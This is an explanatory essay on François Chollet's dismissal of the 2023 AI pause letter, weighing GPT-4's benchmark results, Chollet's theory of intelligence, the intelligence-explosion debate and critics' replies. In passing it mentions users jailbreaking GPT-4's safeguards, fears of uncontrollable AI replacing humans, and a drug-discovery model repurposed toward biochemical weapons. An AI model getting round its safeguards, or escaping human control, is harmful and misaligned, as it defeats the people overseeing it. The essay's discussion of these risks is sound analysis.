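# François Chollet's 2023 rejection of the "Pause Giant AI Experiments" letter and its view of GPT-4

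## What did the pause letter claim about GPT-4?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including some of the best-known AI researchers. François Chollet, a Google engineer with his own theory of what intelligence is and how to measure it, joked about the letter on Twitter (now X). Whether his view of GPT-4 counts against the letter depends on what FLI claimed, and it claimed rather little about GPT-4 itself.

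### GPT-4, AGI and the people involved

GPT-4 is a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns to predict text. According to OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-4*, the base model learned to predict the next word of a document from a huge body of public and licensed text, including right and wrong solutions to maths problems. Such a model may continue a question in many ways that do not help the person asking. So OpenAI trained it further on human feedback, which made it easier to steer but did not improve its exam results. GPT-4 could take both images and text as input and produced text. OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, the same day Fortune published Guzman's *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*.

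Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, but definitions differ on how capable it must be. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) defines AGI as systems "competitive with humanity's best at almost any task". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires only the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Chollet cares less about how many tasks a system can already do than about how efficiently it learns new ones.

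FLI was founded in 2014, and its president is the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. Its staff wrote the letter after consulting outside experts, including Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. The other signatories did not help draft it and first learned of the text when FLI asked them to sign.

Chollet joined Google in 2015, shortly after releasing Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks, and stayed until November 2024. He had also written a best-selling textbook on deep learning. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a benchmark for fairly comparing the reasoning of machines and people. OpenAI's own results include a score of 96.3% on a different test also called "ARC", the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, which consists of multiple-choice science questions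 for schoolchildren.

### What FLI asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is dated 22 March 2023, but it seems to have reached the wider public about a week later. In TIME on 29 March, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described it as "published today".

Counts of the letter's signatures vary. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, put the number at over 30,000 on 31 March. FLI's copy of the letter from 5 May gives 27,565, and a year later FLI again reported more than 30,000. FLI admitted that people had maliciously added some false names in the first days, which may explain the lower count in May. Specialists in measuring machine intelligence disagreed about the letter. Chollet rejected it, but José Hernández-Orallo signed it. Chollet had drawn on Hernández-Orallo's surveys of AI evaluation in 2019 and had thanked him for comments on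 the draft.

FLI's main demand was that all AI labs immediately stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable, and to include every key actor. FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange this quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors and strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm caused by AI and public money for safety research. It conceded in the FAQs that all this would take longer than six months.

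FLI asked AI labs to pause only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Only a handful of companies could train such systems. The pause would not have applied to GPT-4, other systems already on the market, or most AI research.

FLI suggested measuring a model's power by the amount of computation used to train it. But OpenAI withheld that number from its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), along with the model's size and architecture, citing competition and safety. Outsiders therefore could not have said exactly where the threshold fell.

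### Four premises

The case for the pause takes up only a few lines of the letter, and four separate claims run together in them:

- AI systems "are now becoming human-competitive at general tasks".
- Developers may go on to build "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".
- Labs are racing to build systems that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control".
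- People may use AI to "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth", and to automate away jobs, "including the fulfilling ones".

FLI phrased its worries about replacement, propaganda and jobs as questions ("Should we...?"), so they are not quite forecasts. It stated its claims about human-competitive systems and control as fact.

None of the four claims describes GPT-4 as AGI. The term "artificial general intelligence" occurs once in the body of the letter, where FLI quotes an OpenAI statement about when to seek independent review. The letter names GPT-4 only in the threshold for the pause and in the footnotes. The claim about present ability refers to "contemporary AI systems" in general, and the word "becoming" softens it.

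In its FAQs, FLI distinguished current systems, which it called "already human-competitive at a very wide variety of tasks", from AGI, which was further off. It assumed that AGI was possible and would come "sooner than many expected", but added that it might be wrong. Four of the letter's signatories, Bengio, Tegmark, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, later co-authored the 2025 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, which gives GPT-4 an AGI score of 27%. The paper awards up to ten points in each of ten areas of cognition. GPT-4 gets eight for general knowledge and six for reading and writing, but zero for solving unfamiliar problems on the spot and zero for storing new long-term memories. It also gets zero for hearing, though this is less informative because GPT-4 took no sound as input. Weighting the areas differently would change the total, but such a low score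 is still hard to reconcile with the idea that these four signatories thought GPT-4 was AGI.

The letter's claim about present ability and its claim about replacement need different evidence. Anyone can test the first by giving GPT-4 tasks and comparing the results with people's. The second concerns machines that did not exist in March 2023, and it doesn't follow from the first without assuming that more of the same kind of progress leads from systems like GPT-4 to systems that outsmart us. FLI offered little support for that assumption. It said that it knew of no natural law or technical barrier in the way, and that nobody knew the upper bound of current methods. That is a reason for caution, but it does not show that current methods will produce such systems. Someone could accept that GPT-4 does well on exams and still think LLMs are a dead end, or find GPT-4 unimpressive and still worry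 about its successors.

Yudkowsky, who was alarmed about AI, drew the same distinction. He declined to sign the letter because he thought FLI was understating the danger and asking for too little. To him, the key issue was what happens once AI is smarter than people, not "human-competitive" intelligence.

The claim about prediction and control was partly right. OpenAI could predict one thing about GPT-4 very well, namely its final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Its researchers fitted a curve to much smaller models:

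$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $C$ is the computation used in training, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants that the researchers estimated from the data. The constant $c$ is the error that more computation cannot remove. The curve gave GPT-4's loss accurately, even though the small models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems, and its predictions were good for most of them.

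Loss is not the same as ability, though, and OpenAI admitted that some capabilities "remain hard to predict". Its example was a reasoning task on which earlier models had got worse as they grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. On control, the company reported that users could still get round its safeguards with "jailbreaks", prompts that draw out content its rules forbid. The letter's claim that "no one can predict" these systems was therefore too strong if it meant the training process, but reasonable if it meant the next model's abilities.

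The everyday harms depend least on any view about intelligence. Someone who wants to flood the internet with propaganda needs cheap, fluent text, whether or not the machine writing it understands anything. FLI wrote that AI systems "of any capacity" cause harms such as discrimination and misinformation. One of its examples was a very narrow system, a drug-discovery model that researchers had turned to designing biochemical weapons. But this also makes the everyday harms an awkward argument for this particular pause, because existing systems were causing them and FLI proposed to leave those systems in use.

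### The evidence for "human-competitive"

FLI footnoted two works for the claim that AI was becoming human-competitive. One was OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI had run GPT-4 through a long series of exams written for people, under simulated exam conditions and without training it specially for them. The results were very uneven:

| Exam | GPT-4's result | Percentile among human test-takers |
|---|---|---|
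| US Biology Olympiad semifinal | 87 out of 150 | 99th to 100th |
| GRE Verbal (graduate admissions) | 169 out of 170 | about 99th |
| Uniform Bar Exam (law) | 298 out of 400 | about 90th |
| AP Calculus BC | 4 out of 5 | 43rd to 59th |
| AP English Literature | 2 out of 5 | 8th to 22nd |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | rating of 392 | below 5th |

GPT-4's bar exam result made the headlines, partly because GPT-3.5, the previous model, had scored in the bottom tenth. According to *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a later reanalysis by Martinez gave GPT-4 a lower ranking, at the 68th percentile of people who sat the exam in July and the 45th among qualified attorneys. On the written parts, it fell to the 15th percentile among those attorneys. An overall score near the middle of qualified attorneys is still competitive with humans on that exam, so the correction weakens OpenAI's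 headline result more than it weakens FLI's claim.

Exam scores do not necessarily show general ability. Some of the questions had appeared in GPT-4's training data, so OpenAI also scored each exam without them and reported the lower result. This excludes the repeated questions but does less to address the thousands of very similar ones that any large collection of text is likely to contain. OpenAI also acknowledged that GPT-4 invented facts, made reasoning errors and did not learn from experience, and called it "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios".

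The other work was *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), a 155-page paper by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. They spent several months testing an early version of GPT-4 on tasks they made up, and judged the answers themselves. A New York Times report, which appeared in Khaleej Times as *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, describes several of the tests. In one, the researchers asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs in three rows on the book and resting the laptop on them, which gives a flat surface for the bottle and nail.

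In another test, the researchers asked GPT-4 for a program that would draw a unicorn in TikZ, a drawing language, and it wrote one. They then deleted the lines that drew the horn and asked the model to put the horn back, which it did. The second task was the better test, because a model could conceivably reproduce a unicorn program from its training data, but to repair this one it had to work out which code represented the head. The researchers also asked for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and GPT-4 produced one.

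The Microsoft team drew a much bolder conclusion from such cases than FLI did. Fox Business' *Microsoft researchers say GPT-4 shows 'sparks' of human-level performance* quotes them as writing that one could reasonably view GPT-4 as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. FLI cited their paper but did not repeat that sentence, so criticism of the letter for calling GPT-4 an early AGI applies to the Microsoft team's claim instead.

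Maarten Sap, a Carnegie Mellon University professor and critic of the paper, pointed out that the Microsoft team concedes in the introduction that its approach is subjective and informal and may not meet rigorous scientific standards. Ece Kamar, one of the researchers, said that the behaviours were "not always consistent". Outsiders could not rerun the tests, because Microsoft said the public version of GPT-4 was weaker than the one its researchers had used. One good answer to an egg puzzle is a striking anecdote, but it gives no success rate and no comparison with human scores, which the exam results, for all their faults, did provide. The paper was good evidence that GPT-4 could do a surprising range of things, but weak evidence of general intelligence.

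In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) treats the Microsoft paper as the explicit statement of the view that LLMs have a form of general intelligence. Krakauer contrasts this view with Chollet's objection that benchmarks measure skill rather than intelligence. Chollet published that objection in 2019, more than three years before GPT-4 came out.

No lab announced a pause in response to the letter. A year later, Aguirre (2024) wrote for FLI in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up.

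## What did Chollet say, and what was the argument behind it?

In its letter, the Future of Life Institute asked labs to stop training bigger models for six months. Chollet jokingly proposed "a 6 month moratorium on people overreacting to LLMs (in either direction)" instead. Other posts of his about the letter from March or April 2023 are hard to find, so there is little record of what he thought of it. His reasons for doubting that LLMs were close to AGI are much better documented, but he had set most of them out years earlier.

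### The posts

Chollet's joke implies that he thought people were overreacting to LLMs, and the part in brackets includes the people who dismissed them. It is unclear from the joke which of FLI's claims he thought were false. He may have thought that GPT-4 was less capable than the letter implied, that its successors would be harmless, or just that a pause was a silly idea. He also didn't address FLI's proposals on audits, liability and regulators.

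Chollet explained the two directions in another post, from his time at Google. Some people thought that "LLMs are AGI" and others that they were "dumb and useless", and he called both extremes thoughtless. In his view, an LLM is "a big curve fit to a very large dataset". It memorises examples and interpolates (fills in the gaps) between them. He wrote that this can be tremendously useful for automating a known task that resembles the training data, but that it fails when the system has to adapt to something new.

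He had been much harsher on 8 January 2023, two months before GPT-4 came out. Futurism's *Money Trouble* quotes the start of his thread, where he wrote that AI "has so many parallels to 2021 web3 it's making me uncomfortable". Web3 was a plan to rebuild internet services on blockchains, and investors had put a lot of money into it before the market fell. Chollet complained that people were accepting stories about AI "based on zero data", and he called AGI "a pipe dream".

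In the thread, Chollet set out a bull case, in which generative AI would become the normal way to use most software, and a bear case, in which LLMs would find only limited commercial success, in niches such as marketing copy. He expected something in between, nearer the bear case. His forecast was mostly about products and profits, and he made it before OpenAI released GPT-4, so it can't be read as his assessment of that model.

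Calling AGI "a pipe dream" also went further than Chollet's academic work. In 2019 he wrote that people might gradually build AI with human-like generality, and perhaps systems that generalise better than humans do. He probably meant that AGI was out of reach with the technology of the day, though he didn't say so.

### Why a high score may not show intelligence

Chollet's theory starts from the idea that skill is a sign of intelligence in people, but not necessarily in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have been able to learn it, and can probably learn other things too. A machine may have got its skill some other way.

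Chollet described two ways for developers to "buy" skill without intelligence. They can build in their own knowledge of the task, as IBM's engineers did with the chess computer Deep Blue, or add more training data. To show how far data alone can go, he imagined a program that stores a huge table of situations, each with a suitable action. For a new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and copies its action. With enough entries it could play any video game well, because developers can generate unlimited examples of play. But it would be no better at an unfamiliar game than when it started.

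His real example was OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game DotA 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI opened it to the public, ordinary players found within days how to beat it reliably. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

Chollet thought the deep learning models of 2019 were conceptually similar to lookup tables. He allowed that later methods derived from deep learning might generalise better, but a high score on a hard task would not convince him that they did. Researchers would have to measure how efficiently a system learned.

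This argument applies to the exam results that FLI cited. A person can learn enough law to pass the bar exam from a few years of reading, while GPT-4 had far more text to learn from than anyone could read in a lifetime. If Chollet is right, GPT-4's score is good evidence of skill but poor evidence of intelligence. His argument doesn't show that GPT-4 was unintelligent.

### The formula

Chollet defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency: how much skill a system gains from what it already knows and what it experiences, on tasks that require it to generalise. For a system that reaches a set level of skill, the formula, with some of its indices left out, is:

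$$I = \underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \, \frac{GD}{P + E}\right]$$

The symbols mean:

- $I$ is the intelligence of the system over a chosen range of tasks. $\mathrm{Avg}$ averages over every task $T$ in that range.
- $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving task $T$, and $\omega_T$ is the value we place on solving it.
- $C$ is a curriculum, the whole series of situations, responses and feedback that the system goes through in training. The sum covers only the curricula that get the system to the required skill, and $p_C$ is the probability of each one.
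- $GD$ is generalisation difficulty, or how much of the solution the system must work out beyond what its training and starting state supply.
- $P$ stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system has before training. It has nothing to do with the probability $p_C$.
- $E$ is experience, the relevant new information that the system receives in training.

Chollet measured the last three with algorithmic complexity. He wrote $H(s)$ for the length of the shortest program that produces $s$, and $H(s \mid r)$ for the shortest program that produces $s$ when $r$ is available for free. If $Sol$ is the shortest program that solves the task, $TrainSol$ the shortest that does perfectly on the training examples, and $IS_0$ the system before training, then:

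$$GD = \frac{H(Sol \mid TrainSol, IS_0)}{H(Sol)} \qquad P = \frac{H(Sol) - H(Sol \mid IS_0)}{H(Sol)}$$

$$E = \frac{1}{H(Sol)}\sum_t \left[H(Sol \mid IS_t) - H(Sol \mid IS_t, data_t)\right]$$

Here $IS_t$ is the system at training step $t$, and $data_t$ is what it receives at that step. If the system fails to absorb some useful information, that information counts as experience again the next time it appears, so slow learners accumulate more experience.

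As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose that systems A and B both learn a card game until they win 90% of their games. Let $\theta_T = 0.9$ and $\omega_T = 1$, and suppose each system is certain to reach that level. Both start with a tenth of the solution ($P = 0.1$). The training games supply another 0.4, so each must work out the remaining half for itself ($GD = 0.5$). A absorbs the training games the first time through, so its experience is 0.4. B learns nothing from them until the sixth time, so its experience is $6 \times 0.4 = 2.4$. Then:

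$$I_A = 0.9 \times \frac{0.5}{0.1 + 0.4} = 0.9 \qquad I_B = 0.9 \times \frac{0.5}{0.1 + 2.4} = 0.18$$

A and B play equally well, but by this measure A is five times as intelligent.

Nobody can do this calculation for GPT-4, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a job. Chollet hoped only for a computable approximation, and he said that his was not the "one true" definition of intelligence. The formula counts information rather than money or electricity, though he mentioned computation, time and energy as other kinds of efficiency worth measuring. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a 2026 survey, found systems with similar accuracy whose cost efficiency differed more than a thousandfold.

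It isn't obvious what the "system" is in GPT-4's case. For Chollet, the intelligent part of a game-playing AI is the training algorithm, and the finished network is just its product. But GPT-4 can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, after training has ended. A practical workaround is to test the finished model on puzzles it hasn't seen and compare it with people.

### GPT-4 on ARC puzzles

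Chollet built ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, for this kind of test. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids (3.3 on average) that all follow the same hidden rule. In one puzzle, a red object slides towards a blue one until they touch. The solver must work out the rule, and then gets a new input grid and three attempts to draw the output from scratch, with the right dimensions and every square correct.

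The puzzles use no language. Chollet tried to base them only on ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry that people seem to be born with or learn very early. He made 1,000 puzzles and kept 200 private so that developers couldn't write solutions for them in advance. Three people with high IQs worked on the puzzles separately, and at least one of them solved each puzzle.

AI systems were still far from that in spring 2023. The best result on the hidden puzzles was about 31%, from a combination of two programs written for a 2020 competition. Chollet confirmed on 7 April that this was still the record, according to *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023). LLMs did worse, with best scores of around 10–12% on samples of ARC puzzles, against 84% for people in one small study, according to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning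 Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023).

Moskvichev and colleagues thought that ARC might be too hard to reveal much, and that solving one puzzle about counting doesn't prove a grasp of counting. So they wrote easier puzzles around 16 concepts, with 30 test grids for each. They recruited 482 people online and dropped 67 who gave nonsensical explanations or failed very simple puzzles. The remaining 415 each tried about 17 puzzles. GPT-4 was given the same grids as rows of numbers, with each colour represented by a number.

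It scored below 30% on 15 of the 16 concepts, while people scored above 80% on all of them. But the prompt was very bare. In November, Mitchell and colleagues tried again with full instructions and a solved example, and asked GPT-4 for another answer when it got one wrong, up to three in all. These are some of the results, with GPT-4 on its least random setting:

| Concept | People | GPT-4, May 2023 | GPT-4, November 2023 |
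|---|---|---|---|
| Top and bottom (2D) | 95% | 23% | 60% |
| Above and below | 90% | 23% | 50% |
| Inside and outside | 91% | 10% | 30% |
| Counting | 88% | 13% | 27% |
| Extracting objects | 86% | 3% | 13% |
| All 16 concepts | 91% | 19% | 33% |

The gain shows how much the first result depended on how the researchers prompted GPT-4. GPT-4 still did much worse than people. On the simplest puzzles, it got 69% and people got 95%, a human score that includes everyone the first study had dropped.

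People see the puzzles as grids, while GPT-4 has to read them as numbers, which could put it at a disadvantage. Mitchell and colleagues therefore gave images of the simplest puzzles to GPT-4V, the version that accepts pictures, and it solved only about 25% of them. But GPT-4V often couldn't describe the grids correctly, so some of its failures probably came from misreading the images rather than from poor reasoning.

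These results support Chollet's claim that GPT-4 was weak at novelty, but not the idea that it only memorised. In January 2025, in a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Chollet wrote that failing ARC-AGI-1 meant a "near-total inability to adapt or problem-solve in unfamiliar situations". But GPT-4 solved a third of the easier puzzles, which Moskvichev's team had only just written. Some of these puzzles can be solved with shortcuts, such as copying the input grid, though probably too few to explain that score.

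ARC-type scores can also make a system look more capable than it is. The winning program from the 2020 competition got 52% on the easier puzzles, well above GPT-4, by searching through combinations of 142 hand-written grid operations. Its author wrote that he didn't feel it "brings us closer to AGI". Chollet had warned in 2019 that ARC might be solvable by unintelligent shortcuts, and that nobody had yet shown that scores on it predicted success elsewhere. *PotARCin* (2026) notes that AI systems have since nearly reached the maximum score on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-4's low scores therefore reflect the 2023 model, not a permanent limit.

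### The 2017 essay on runaway AI

Chollet had separate reasons for doubting that AI would suddenly surpass humans. His essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) argued against the idea that an AI slightly better than people at designing AI would design a better one, which would design one better still, and so on. The philosopher David Thorstad lists Nick Bostrom, David Chalmers and Stuart Russell among the defenders of a closely related idea, the singularity hypothesis.

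Chollet argued that intelligence always fits a particular body and environment, so a human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive long. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He added that people with very high IQs don't take over the world, because their surroundings limit what they can do. He also argued that we already have self-improving systems, such as science. Science produces tools that help with more science, yet in his view it advances at a steady pace, because bottlenecks appear as fast as the tools improve.

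Chollet expected civilisation as a whole to create superhuman AI over a very long time. But he argued that such an AI could not then build a better one alone, "no more than any of us can".

Yudkowsky answered the essay almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. On the theorem, he pointed out that we don't face all possible problems, only those of a world full of patterns. His example was Laplace's rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, the rule gives the chance of another head as:

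$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

After four heads and no tails, the rule gives heads a probability of 5/6. It is more general than a program that always predicts 73% heads, because it can learn any bias. A person is more general still, and would notice a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails. A machine could be more general than a person in the same sense, whatever the theorem implies about worlds without patterns. Chollet came close to granting this in 2019, when he noted that the theorem assumes all problems are equally likely, which isn't true of the problems relevant to our universe.

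Yudkowsky's main objection was that machines need not share human limits. No human could work out all of Go strategy alone and then beat the masters, but DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero did so in three days of playing against itself. By the same reasoning, a chimpanzee who judged what intelligence can achieve by looking at the smartest chimps would have wrongly ruled out the rockets that humans build.

This is a good reply to the argument from high IQs. It is less clear whether the Go example applies to AI research. A program can play millions of games cheaply and gets each result immediately, while many AI experiments are slow and expensive. In his 2019 paper, Chollet wrote that he knew of no use for AlphaGo or its successor AlphaZero outside board games. Whether the comparison holds depends largely on whether an AI can practise research in anything like the way AlphaGo Zero practised Go.

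Yudkowsky also asked what would happen if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster. He granted that waiting for experiments might hold the speedup to fiftyfold, but found it hard to believe that progress wouldn't speed up at all. He agreed that recent scientific progress looked roughly linear, but blamed human bureaucracy and noted that the world economy had still grown exponentially. He claimed only that Chollet hadn't shown an intelligence explosion to be impossible, which seems right, and didn't claim to have proved that one would happen.

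### Does weakness at novelty mean there is nothing to fear?

Chollet didn't make this argument about the letter in any post that is easy to find, but others came closer. The blog post *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* starts from the point that people worried about extinction have spent decades thinking about AGI, and "LLMs are just not AGI". The post then sensibly goes through possible ways for an LLM to kill everyone, since the first point isn't enough on its own.

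It isn't enough because a system can do harm without being good at novelty. Chollet himself wrote that you don't need intelligence to be useful at known tasks, and the same is true of being harmful at them. If developers can produce skill by training on data, as he argued, they can produce skill at writing propaganda too. Weakness at novelty may even make control harder, since a system that works well in testing could fail in unfamiliar situations.

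The argument is more plausible for FLI's worry about machines that outsmart and replace us, since that would probably require adapting to new situations, but even here it is partly open to dispute. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of settings, and holds that even very capable AI will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks. On that view, an AI that fails at coloured grids could still have great ability elsewhere.

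Even if Chollet was right about GPT-4, FLI wanted to pause the training of GPT-4's successors, so his argument also depends on the premise that labs would not soon build systems that handle novelty well. GPT-4's scores on grid puzzles can't establish that. The lookup-table argument gives some support, because it implies that more data of the same kind won't help, but it doesn't apply to new methods. Chollet had suggested some in 2019, including AI that writes a small program to solve each new puzzle, and he hoped that other researchers would take them up.

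His theory suggests a different objection to the pause. If bigger LLMs were a dead end, halting them for six months would have delayed the wrong research and done little to prevent the dangerous kind of AI. This objection holds only if the labs would have used their extra computing power to build bigger LLMs, but FLI's limit applied to any system more powerful than GPT-4, whatever method its developers used.

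## What replies did this position meet?

Direct replies to Chollet's joke about the letter are hard to find. The closest is a June 2024 interview, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel challenged him about LLMs but didn't bring up the letter. Others defended the letter against the view that GPT-4 was too limited to justify alarm, but they weren't responding to Chollet himself. Some of them shared his low opinion of LLMs.

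### Other doubters

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that he disagreed with the letter's premise. He also regarded LLMs as an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI, a phrase Chollet used in 2024.

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, objected more to the proposed pause. Fortune (2023) reported his view that only governments could enforce a moratorium, and that having them pause technologies they didn't understand would be "awful innovation policy". After many AI scientists signed a separate statement on extinction risk in May 2023, Ng also wrote in The Batch's *Bengio, Too, is Anxious About AI* that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction.

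FLI's letter cited a paper on the dangers of LLMs co-written by Emily Bender, a linguist, and Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team. They and two co-authors liked some of FLI's recommendations, such as watermarking, but complained of "fearmongering and AI hype", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. VentureBeat reported that Bender told her followers the harms of LLMs had "never been about 'too powerful AI'" but were about things like concentrated power and a polluted information ecosystem.

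The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected further objections in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*. The economist Robin Hanson saw little risk of AGI, and pointed out that only an indefinite pause could "ensure safety". Jessica Taylor thought LLM research was a distraction that made AGI less likely, so she saw no reason to obstruct it.

LeCun's and Taylor's objections depend on LLMs being a poor route to AGI. Bender's objection and Ng's complaint about governments don't depend on this, so Bender and Ng could have rejected the letter even if they had thought Chollet was wrong about GPT-4.

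### Harm without AGI

Gary Marcus agreed with Chollet about LLMs but signed the letter anyway. He called them "shallow, and not close to AGI" but thought they could "still do real damage", VentureBeat reported. He gave his reasons in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, published just before the letter was due to come out. His near-term worry was "Mediocre AI", meaning unreliable systems that companies deploy widely and connect to other software.

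Marcus argued that the critical variable was power, which often comes down to access, since an idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. He noted that the company Adept had just raised $350 million to let LLMs operate almost any software, and that Europol, the EU's police agency, expected criminals to use LLMs for more convincing fraud on a larger scale. The Future of Life Institute made a similar argument in its FAQs, telling readers who thought AGI was hype "That's OK", because people could misuse increasingly powerful systems whatever anyone called them.

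Many signatories seem to have thought along these lines. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories and got 37 contributions, including 21 interviews. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario described in parts of the letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought both the letter's request and its reasons were wrong. They and others signed mainly to get developers, regulators or the public to pay attention. The sample is small, and people who answer such emails may not be typical, but the responses show that people could sign the letter without believing AGI was close.

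Chollet later granted part of this. When Patel asked whether AI could replace all remote workers while only memorising, Chollet said that memorisation can automate "almost anything" as long as the work doesn't change. He doubted that programming met this condition, and predicted that there would be more software engineers in five years. But his theory implies that FLI's question about automating away jobs arises even without AGI.

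As an argument for the pause, this has the same weakness as FLI's worry about everyday harms, because the pause would have left existing systems in use. Companies could have kept giving GPT-4 more access without training a bigger model. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI had already connected it to plug-ins less than two weeks after its release.

In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was spending the year at OpenAI, asked whether some signatories had been ridiculing GPT until "approximately last week", before declaring that it could be existentially dangerous. He found such a change confusing. He argued that if GPT-4 was dangerous because it was too stupid, GPT-5 should be smarter and therefore safer, so labs should scale up as fast as possible. If GPT-4 was dangerous because it was too smart, he asked why the signatories wouldn't say so.

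Marcus reasonably answers that a somewhat smarter model may still make serious mistakes, and that companies will probably trust it with much more. He also stopped short of the claim that Aaronson found most puzzling. CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) reports that he did not sign the extinction statement in May.

Aaronson addressed his challenge to people who had signed the letter, so it doesn't apply to Chollet. Chollet had been rude about AI hype in January, but he didn't go on to call GPT-4 an existential threat. He also rejected the view that LLMs were useless. It would be fairer to ask him how sure he was that the next few models would have the same weakness.

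### Acting before anyone is sure

Yoshua Bengio, who signed the letter largely out of uncertainty, wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that he probably wouldn't have signed such a letter a year earlier, but that progress had unexpectedly accelerated. He said the letter did not claim GPT-4 would become autonomous, which would be "technically wrong", but he argued that nobody could be certain such tools, "now or in the future", would not be used catastrophically. Because laws and treaties take years, he wanted the public debate to start at once.

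Mowshowitz expected little direct benefit from the pause, because he thought it would barely slow progress and GPT-5 was unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. He still supported it as practice in cooperating. At most four organisations could have trained something beyond GPT-4 within six months, so this was a relatively easy time to find out whether they could cooperate. If they waited until the danger was obvious, they would have to learn to coordinate during an emergency.

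He also thought training was the right place to intervene, because a large training run is slow and expensive and needs a lot of specialised equipment, whereas almost anyone can build on an existing model. He made a similar case for the safety tests that the Alignment Research Center (unrelated to the ARC puzzles) had run on GPT-4. They were useful practice, he argued, even though they would have come too late to prevent a disaster and the final model was substantially more capable than the version tested.

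In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus later wrote that he would bet a lot on LLMs bringing diminishing returns, but "wouldn't bet the entire species on it". He argued that even a 5% chance that he was wrong was enough reason to start preparing immediately.

This argument works well against someone who is only fairly confident that AGI is far off. But it supports preparation in general, and a pause is just one way to prepare. It could also justify stopping almost any new technology. Aaronson asked whether the signatories would have paused the printing press, and how they would know when it was safe to resume. Mowshowitz replied that he would not have paused it, because it was never going to wipe us out, and that he would resume once robust checks showed an acceptably small risk of extinction. That answer is reasonable for him but less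 useful to FLI, because FLI also wanted confidence that the effects of powerful AI would be positive, and Mowshowitz himself thought no new technology with widespread effects could meet that standard.

Mowshowitz also conceded that people who believed AGI was "almost certainly quite far" away, or that LLMs were not speeding up progress towards it, "probably shouldn't support the letter". Chollet appears to have held the second belief, at least by 2024, so Mowshowitz's case doesn't show that he was inconsistent in rejecting the pause. To change Chollet's mind, someone would have had to show that LLMs were on the path to AGI.

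### Had GPT-4 already shown generality?

Some people thought GPT-4 had settled this. Aaronson called its abilities "jaw-droppingly spectacular" and was impressed that it could edit images through their source code, which nobody had programmed it to do. The Future of Life Institute described current systems as "becoming quite general", and Microsoft's "Sparks" paper went further. According to Mowshowitz, even Yudkowsky had moderated his view that LLMs weren't on a path to superintelligence.

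Chollet told Patel that GPT-4 had more skills than earlier models but "the same degree of generalization". His example was the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. He said LLMs could handle shifts of three or five, which are common online, but failed with a shift of nine. A system that had learned the general rule would handle every shift equally well.

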